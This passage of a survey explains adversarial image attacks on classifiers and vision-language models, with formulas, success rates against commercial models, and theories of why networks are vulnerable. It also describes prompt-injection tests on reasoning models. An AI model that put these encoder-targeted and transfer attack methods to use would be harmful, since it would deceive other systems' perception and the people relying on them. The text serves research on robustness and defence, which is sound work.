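FGSM and PGD are *white-box* attacks because they need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Many companies keep their weights secret, so outside attackers have to use *black-box* attacks, in which they can at most send the model pictures and read its answers. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a single picture, and more efficient methods still need many.

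An adversarial example designed for one network often fools another, a property called *transfer*. An attacker can therefore run a white-box attack on a public model and use the resulting image against a secret one.

Szegedy and colleagues showed that perturbations made to fool one network can also fool another that learned from different pictures. They split the MNIST training digits in half and trained different networks on each half. Perturbations just large enough to fool a network trained on the first half caused a network trained on the second to misclassify only 5.9% of pictures. When they enlarged the same perturbations by about 60%, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of equal strength.

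According to Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial examples transfer between networks because the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact values. To fool a second network, a perturbation only needs to point in roughly the same direction as that network's gradient, and networks that learn the same task tend to have similar gradients. The team tested a deep network and a simple softmax classifier on adversarial examples designed for the deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, which is hard to explain if their errors are unrelated.

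The last two rows of the table show that the choice of substitute matters a lot. PGD examples from a network with the same protective training cut the target's accuracy to 64.2%, but those from an ordinary network barely affected it. An attacker who guesses wrong about the target's training may achieve little.

### A tank described as an ambulance

Many current systems describe a picture in words instead of choosing from a list of labels. In a typical vision-language model, an *image encoder* turns the picture into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, which tend to be similar for pictures with similar content. A small connecting network converts the embeddings into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so an attacker who controls the embeddings controls the information about the picture that reaches the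 language model.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the encoder. They took a source picture, such as a tank, and a target picture, such as an ambulance, and calculated the target's embedding once. Then they altered the source in 50 small steps, using an iterated form of FGSM. Each step reduced the average squared difference between the two embeddings:

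loss = D(v(x + δ), v(x_target))

Here v is the encoder and D is that difference. After every step, the attack cuts the changes back to the budget. With ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B described the altered photograph as an ambulance, though it still looked like a tank to a person.

The untargeted version pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original's. It has to begin with a tiny amount of random noise, because without it the two embeddings are identical and the gradient of their squared difference is zero.

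They tested four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet pictures. Each model described the altered picture in one sentence, and another language model judged whether the sentence matched the description of the target. Because the pairs were random, the attack could require a model to describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. At ε = 0.05, it succeeded on 41% of pairs with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling ε raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL to 25% but did not improve it on Phi-3.5-Vision.

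Untargeted attacks succeeded between 93% and 99.8% of the time on all four models. Success was much easier to achieve than in targeted attacks, because the judge only had to find that the main idea, object or action had changed. A sentence with the right object doing the wrong thing could count. Still, targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded 2% of the time and untargeted ones 93%, which shows that a model may be very easy to confuse even if it is very hard to steer towards a chosen description.

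Attacking the encoder alone also takes little compute. The encoders contain between 1.6% and 18% of their models' parameters. On one graphics processor, an attack on Qwen's encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack on the whole model had produced nothing after 20 minutes.

A better language model might not help against this attack. If the altered tank had exactly the same embedding as the ambulance, no language model could tell them apart from the embedding alone. The pixels still show a tank, so the system as a whole has misinterpreted its input, but the language model has received misleading data. Real attacks only bring the embeddings closer together, so some evidence of the tank may survive. A better encoder could also keep the two embeddings apart.

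If the target's encoder is secret, the attacker has to rely on transfer again. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that the perturbation must change the output of an unfamiliar encoder, and that this change must then survive the connecting network and the language model to alter the answer. They compared which parts of a picture matter most to different models. The top fifth of image patches for a version of CLIP, a widely used encoder, and the top fifth for the vision-language model LLaVA had an overlap of 0.112 (the patches in both sets divided by the patches in either). Two random selections would score about 0.11. An attacker who concentrates on the parts that matter to the substitute may therefore be altering parts that the target largely ignores. They instead concentrate the changes on whatever a caption of the picture mentions, since those regions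 matter more consistently across models.

Another remedy is to use several substitutes at once. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, state the search as

maximise over δ: (1/M) × Σ sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x_target)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E₁ to E_M are the substitute encoders and sim measures how similar two embeddings are. A perturbation that brings the source close to the target for all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, added random cropping at every step, so that parts of the picture have to resemble the target as well as the whole. Most of their attacks failed without it.

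Shahgir and colleagues tested an existing attack of this type, using three substitute models and 300 steps. It made six open models describe the target picture in 61.6% of cases at ε = 16/255, but in only 22.5% at 8/255. The researchers also trained a network to produce perturbations directly, without a new search for every picture. At ε = 16/255, the network succeeded in 53.4% of cases with about 1/150 of the computation. Starting the full search from the network's output raised the rate to 69%. This combined method also worked on leading commercial models whose weights are secret, though its success rate varied among them.

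## Why are vision models open to such changes?

An attacker can follow a network's gradient to find small changes to an image that greatly change the output, but the gradient doesn't explain why training leaves the network sensitive to them. The cause matters because better training could remove the weakness if it comes from how engineers train networks, whereas every classifier has it if it follows from the geometry of images. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation, and several of the proposed ones could be true at once.

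### Networks that are too nearly linear

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to networks behaving almost linearly close to a given picture, which lets many tiny changes add up. If they are right, the weakness does not depend on the training data, and even an untrained network should have it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* contains a proof of this for many convolutional networks, a common kind that slides small filters across an image.

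The proof concerns a network with random weights that gives one of two answers, depending on whether its output is positive or negative. With high probability, three things hold:

- the output is no further from zero than some constant a;
- the gradient has a length of at least C;
- the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of the picture.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the answer flips. The third condition is a precise version of local linearity. The distance needed is roughly the picture's L2 norm divided by √n, times a constant that depends on the architecture. For a picture with n = 150,528 values, √n is about 388.

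The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth non-linear steps, which excludes the widely used ReLU (a step that replaces negative numbers with zero). It is also about untrained networks, which have not learned to give correct answers. The proof shows that architecture alone can make a network this sensitive, but training might remove the sensitivity or add other causes.

Trained networks are less linear than this account suggests. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) objects that the account does not easily explain why attacks with many short steps work better than attacks with a single long one. Both would work equally well on a truly linear function.

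### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. Standard training optimizes a network only for accuracy, so the network learns to use any pattern that predicts the label, including ones people can't perceive.

They define a *feature* as a function φ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

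average of y × φ(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst perturbation within the budget:

average of [ the minimum over δ of y × φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the correct class in unaltered images, but an attacker can alter an image so that it no longer does. Suppose ear shape has an average of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1, to 0.7. Ear shape is still useful. If a faint texture has an average of 0.5 and the attacker can lower it by 2, it falls to −1.5 and predicts the wrong class.

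Their best-known experiment used the CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered every picture of a dog very slightly so that a standard network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did the same with the other classes, so to a person every label in the new training set looked wrong. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

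The new network scored 44% on the test, according to the blog version of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, when guessing would give 10%. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one could have learned only from what was visible, so it would have learned to call dogs cats and failed almost the whole test. The perturbations that turned dogs into "cats" must therefore have contained something that also helps to identify real cats. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns.

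In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures. They used a network that had already had adversarial training to build new versions that kept only the features it used. They started each new version from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer gave nearly the same numbers as for the original. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with good accuracy both on clean photographs and under attack.

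Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). A new network trained on the mislabelled pictures again learned to classify real ones. The cleaned pictures gave much weaker protection than adversarial training, with robust accuracies of 2.0% and 61.6% respectively at a budget of 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found that the cleaned pictures still contained non-robust features.

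They also showed that some adversarial examples don't use such features at all. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' output. If it did, the attack had probably altered a pattern in the data. If only the original changed its answer, the attack had found a "bug", a blind spot specific to that network's weights. Bugs made up a sizable share of successful attacks when only small changes to the image were allowed, while data patterns dominated when larger changes were allowed. Bugs were also more fragile. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while 86% of examples designed to fool only the original network went back to the original label.

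So the account of Ilyas and colleagues is well supported for many attacks, but not all. The account also suggests that higher accuracy alone will not make a network robust, because a network's accuracy comes partly from fragile patterns.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" differently, to mean a property that a network represents internally, such as "has wheels". They commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 512 neurons can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that in the layer, some directions must overlap, and features share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls features *superposed* if their directions overlap but a decoder can still recover each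 one's value to a given accuracy.

The overlap causes interference. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

An ordinary picture activates few features, so their overlaps add little to the reading for any other feature. An attacker can activate many at once. Suppose that 100 unrelated features each overlap with "has wheels" by 0.05. Raising one of them by 0.2 adds only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the reading for wheels, but raising all 100 adds 1.

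Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a small artificial task. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence, so they could calculate whether a perturbation had changed the right answer. They found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many internal dimensions as classes. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and accuracy under attack fell as the compression increased. Networks trained on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks made for one network also worked on another. That figure rose to 98% when the inputs were strongly correlated, which forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements.

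They also found that PGD's perturbations closely matched the best ones they had derived from the arrangement of features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). This is weaker evidence than the comparison between compressed and uncompressed networks. In their linear network, the derived perturbation is the gradient of the gap between two class scores, so an attack that follows the gradient should match it with or without superposition.

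In real image classifiers, the effect depended heavily on compression. Stevinson and colleagues forced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network through a narrow bottleneck and used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes it did not target. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

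Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 neurons, vulnerability increased with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. They also reinterpret the mislabelled dogs, suggesting that the perturbations could teach a new network about cats because they activate interfering combinations of useful features.

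For ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody has a way to alter superposition directly in a real network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a *sparse autoencoder* could reconstruct the network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents this activity using a few features at a time. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, as they had predicted. Such tools call for caution, however, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose feature directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

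If Gorton and Lewis are right, making a network more robust means reducing superposition, which would also reduce how much the network can represent. Superposition lets a network represent as much as a much larger network could without it.

### The images a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole set of images that a network would confidently call a cat, including images that no camera would ever take. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for the class:

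{ x in [0, 1]ⁿ : p(cat | x) > 0.9 }

Here p(cat | x) is the probability that the network gives to "cat" for image x. Each sample from the set comes from a new search that starts from random noise, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The search raises p(cat | x) step by step, as PGD does but without a perturbation budget, and stops when the probability passes 0.9.

They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary. From the samples' covariance matrix they obtain its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which are the variances along n perpendicular directions. The *participation ratio* is

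d = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

It equals n if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance lies in one direction. Variances of 10, 10 and 1 give 21² ÷ 201, or about 2.2, because the third direction contributes little.

| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Manifold of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
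| Manifold of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Manifold of a standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| Manifold of CLIP, for a described scene or for gibberish | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the standard network.

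CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and the manifold here is the set of images that score above 0.6. This threshold is strict, since photographs of cats score only about 0.3 against a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat". Even so, the manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" had at least as many dimensions as the one for "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and samples from both looked like noise.

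Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set comes close to every image, so a dog is never far from something the network would call a cat. They illustrate this with a simplified manifold, a d-dimensional ellipsoid in the n-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance to it from a random image is about

(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For n = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with full dimension. That is still a long way for an attacker. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3, so the simplified model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

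They then tested the hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from a standard one with 0% robust accuracy to some with more than 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and those manifolds lay further from random images. For the most robust networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional manifolds looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise.

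The correlation is clear, but it doesn't establish causation, because the study didn't change a manifold's dimension directly and then measure robustness. Adversarial training, the usual way of making networks robust, may lower the dimension and raise the robustness separately. Fragility may instead produce the high dimension, which is plausible given the sampling method. Each search starts from noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so sensitive that the search ends after a tiny movement, the samples are still nearly the original noise and have nearly its dimension. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 may also matter. It is far stricter for robust networks, which typically give 60–70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, than for standard ones, which often give 95% or more.

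People would not recognise a cat in the noise that most of these networks confidently label "cat", so there is a real mismatch between the networks' labels and human judgement. The comparison with photographs probably exaggerates it, though, because people would also recognise a cat in many noisy or recoloured images that no camera would produce.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some theorists have argued that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues studied two classes of points on concentric high-dimensional spheres, and used the spheres' geometry to show that even a very accurate classifier has adversarial examples there. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) traces the later theorems to this work.

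These theorems rely on *concentration of measure*. The cube [0, 1]ⁿ contains every possible picture with n colour values. If a region fills at least half of the cube, the share of the cube further than ε from that region, in straight-line distance, is at most e^(−πε²). For ε = 2 this is about 3.5 in a million, so almost every picture is within 2 of the region. By comparison, two random pictures with 150,528 values are about 158 apart. In a picture of this size, a change of length 2 spread evenly alters each colour value by only 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

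Shafahi and colleagues used this to prove a theorem about any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. Let U be the highest density that the pictures of this class reach anywhere in the cube. A random picture of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) ÷ (2πε)

If the class were spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, U would be 10, and the probability for ε = 2 would exceed 99.999%.

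But real classes aren't spread out like this. Almost every point in the cube is noise, and photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of it, so U may be enormous. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its pictures in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). This is because a picture is safe from changes of size ε only if it lies at least that far inside the region with its label, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

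A robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that are well separated. It gives each class its own region plus a margin of ε around it. Without the separation, two classes might occupy the same small region. This result is consistent with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which guarantees little when U is very large. Pal and colleagues point to human vision as a sign that a robust classifier exists for natural images, but the result does not show how to find one.

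Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested which theorem fits real pictures. They fitted a box around each class in three collections, of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated images, and expressed its volume as e^(−an). For the seeds, the average a rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the classes' volume shrinks extremely fast as resolution increases. The figures are rough, because fitting the boxes took at least 30,000 pictures per class, most of them flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies. But for values anywhere near these, Shafahi and colleagues' lower bound on the probability is below zero and so guarantees nothing. It is generally too hard to test whether the classes are also far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

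Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to make as resolution rose. For the most robust network on the food pictures, the typical change per colour value needed for a 90% success rate fell from about 4.5 (out of 255) at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.9 at 400 by 400. Other architectures and defences showed broadly the same trend. The total length of the perturbation grew from about 2.0 to 5.2, so the pictures had not moved closer to the wrong class in straight-line distance. The larger picture has 39 times as many values, and the attacker could spread the change over all of them, much as the linear account would suggest.

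Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data's geometry or the networks' architecture. The proof about random convolutional networks shows that architecture alone can make a network vulnerable before training, but nobody has shown how much of a trained network's vulnerability architecture explains.

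## Do more capable models resist adversarial images better?

A network that recognises ordinary photographs better is not necessarily harder to fool. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, a network trained in the standard way correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range.

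Three measurements are easy to confuse here. For a classifier f and pictures x with correct labels y:

- *ordinary accuracy* is the share of pictures for which f(x) = y;
- *noise tolerance* is the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is random;
- *robust accuracy* is the share of pictures for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget.

A network can have high noise tolerance and low robust accuracy, because random noise rarely produces the changes that fool it. *PRBench* (2025) is a separate benchmark for noise tolerance, which it calls "probabilistic robustness". Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker's budget includes making no change, but the two don't necessarily rise together.

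### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues practised it, is still the main way to raise robust accuracy. It is called a *min-max problem* because training minimises a loss that the attack maximises.

Suppose the weights have only two possible settings. Setting A has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 4.0 on the worst pictures within the budget. For setting B, the losses are 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training minimizes the first loss, so it produces A. Adversarial training minimizes the second, so it produces B, although B is worse on ordinary pictures.

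Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that attacking every training picture with ten steps of PGD makes each training step take nine times as much compute.

Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images, and papers on them seldom state by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where there were figures for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The difference was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255, and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, while the ten most robust networks average 93.65%.

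Adversarial training also requires engineers to choose in advance which changes to defend against, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. The protection extends to some other changes, but not all. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), networks trained against L∞ attacks also beat the previous best results for such networks against L2 and L1 attacks, by about 14 and 13 points. (The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.) In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures overlaid with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks then handled patterns of other shapes and sizes, but not colours absent from their training.

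### Ten years of progress on small photographs

RobustBench tests most of its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
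| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points in the two years after 2018 and by only 8 in the next four. The 2024 network still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered that to 73.10%. Attacks succeed more often on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench has 75.22% ordinary accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports 71.0% robust accuracy for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images, though at the smaller budget of 4/255.

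Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more of the same would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results to a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms towards zero, but E stays the same. The researchers also accounted for the quality of the synthetic images. Even with unlimited images as good as real ones, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction is uncertain because it extends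 so far beyond the data, and a better training method would change it.

Part of the remaining gap came from a fault in the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. They and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, often failed to see the original object too, and the team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid. Some showed nothing clear, and in others the attack had turned the original object into a recognisable object of the wrong class. If people got all the test pictures outside those 2,629 right, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

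This qualifies the usual assumption that people easily recognise an object after changes of 8/255. The assumption generally holds for attacks on ordinary networks, whose perturbations look like faint noise. Most such noise doesn't affect a robust network, so an attack on it has to change what the picture appears to show, and small changes are enough to do that in a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. However, the study used only three judges, all from the same research team, and they knew what it was about.

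### Larger models and unusual pictures

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They shifted colours and brightness, laid patterns over pictures, manipulated objects in them, added blur and similar damage, and used drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects. These are black-box changes, and the researchers did not search for the most damaging one for each picture. The results therefore measure something closer to noise tolerance than to robust accuracy, although the researchers call the changes attacks.

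On these tests, more capable models did better. The average share of correctly classified pictures that a change turned into errors fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Large models usually have large training sets, so Zimmerli and colleagues also estimated the two effects together:

error share = −0.46 × log₁₀(data) − 12.53 × log₁₀(size) + 137.67

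In this estimate, training on a hundred times more images lowers the error share by less than one point, while using a hundred times more parameters lowers it by 25 points. The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an error share of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Models trained on 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it.

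People still did better than the models. Six participants sorted pictures into ten classes under the pattern that had been hardest for some of the models, and averaged above 93% accuracy at every strength of the pattern. At the greatest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people identified correctly.

Scale therefore helps with pictures that are odd or damaged, but this doesn't show that it also protects a model from an attacker who searches for its weak points. The top network in the RobustBench table ranks first because it was trained against such a search, and the ordinary network with slightly higher accuracy has no measurable protection.

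### Attacks on leading multimodal models

Nobody outside the companies can compute the gradients of the leading commercial models, so researchers make adversarial images using open models and test whether they transfer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, first find which parts of a picture matter to a model by covering one area at a time with a grey square. For each of 40 areas, they ask the model to describe the picture, to say whether it shows the object they want the model to report, and to accept a hint that it does. This takes 121 questions, including one about the uncovered picture. They apply the largest perturbations to the areas where the answers change most. The attack then uses eight open image encoders to push the picture's embedding towards that of an unrelated target picture, in 300 steps.

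They tried this on 100 pairs of pictures. A language model compared the commercial model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target, and gave them a similarity score from 0 to 1. Success meant a score of at least 0.3, but they also report stricter thresholds and smaller budgets:

| Budget | Required similarity | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
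| 16/255 | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 4/255 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Three people who judged 300 of the descriptions without knowing the scores agreed with the automatic verdict 93.7% of the time, even though its threshold of 0.3 sounds lenient. The attack usually conveys the general idea of the target but seldom its details. Only 13–22% of the descriptions contained all three keywords chosen for the target. The attacker also doesn't need to question the commercial model beforehand. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy questioned an open model instead, the success rates at 16/255 were still 93%, 81% and 64%.

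A single failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, Li and colleagues' random-cropping attack succeeded on only 9% of pairs, while the new attack succeeded on 70% with the same budget.

Newer models are not consistently more resistant. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an improvement to the cropping attack, which kept changing direction because two crops of a picture can share most of their pixels and still produce almost unrelated gradients. This happens because the encoders divide an image into fixed squares, and a small shift changes what falls into each square. Averaging the gradients from several crops keeps what they have in common. With this and other changes, the attack's success rate rose from 40% to 61% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6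 Astra, and from 85% to 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Between one model generation and the next, the original cropping attack's success rate fell from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The older models' figures come from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy and the newer ones' from Zhao and colleagues. The two studies may have used different pictures, budgets or scoring, so the exact sizes of these changes mean little. Still, a general improvement in robustness is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions. They could instead come from new image encoders that happen to be more or less similar to the open ones the attacker uses.

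*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small commercial GPT-5 models resisted one existing attack better than their GPT-4.1 counterparts. The attack altered pictures and their captions together, and the models had to judge whether each caption matched its picture. It succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. These rates are for attackers without the model's weights, and an attacker who had them would presumably do better.

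### Does longer reasoning help?

Many language models can reason at length before they answer, and developers can control roughly how long. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether longer reasoning protects o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, from attacks. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker wrote to try to make the model answer 42. For any fixed effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when attackers hid instructions in a web page the model was reading.

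Reasoning helped less when it was unclear what the model should do, as with some requests for harmful information that also has harmless uses. Attackers kept finding wordings that worked in these cases. Human attackers also still succeeded, but they needed an average of 22.6 attempts at the longest reasoning setting, compared with 11.0 at the shortest. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes them less robust if an attacker can access the reasoning steps.

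With images, extra reasoning made only a small difference in two studies. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered, at a perturbation budget of 16/255, to fool Google's older Bard chatbot. The model made errors on 46% of them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that it still made errors on 39% with the most reasoning tested. The photographs weren't altered to fool o1 specifically, so an attack designed for it would probably have caused more errors. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested a version of their attack that never queries its target. It succeeded on 64% of pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on 60% when the model used extended reasoning. With 100 pairs, a difference of four points could easily be chance.

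McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. They compared three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on the same 200 photographs. The versions differed in how much adversarial training they had received, and each answered multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning:

| Adversarial training | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
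|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light, image encoder only | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Only the two gains in the lower rows were statistically significant at the 1% level. Size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training. The far larger Llama-3.2-Vision-90B went from 27.0% to 27.5% on a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible answers.

A photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, shows why. An open reasoning model with an ordinary image encoder mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer. After light adversarial training of the encoder, the same model noted the snout 28 times. As with the tank that a model described as an ambulance, the language model can reason only about what the encoder passes on, so more reasoning cannot recover details the encoder leaves out.

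McDonald and colleagues also tried white-box attacks with a budget of 64/255. They gave the models extra computation crudely, by repeating the part of the prompt that contradicted the attacker. Five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed for success from 6.2 to 7.4 in the ordinary model, and from 25.4 to 63.2 in the one with extensive adversarial training. To make this robust model call a football a cube, the attack had to make the ball look like a cube, so it was forging a picture of something else rather than exploiting a quirk of the network.

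### A superhuman player with a blind spot

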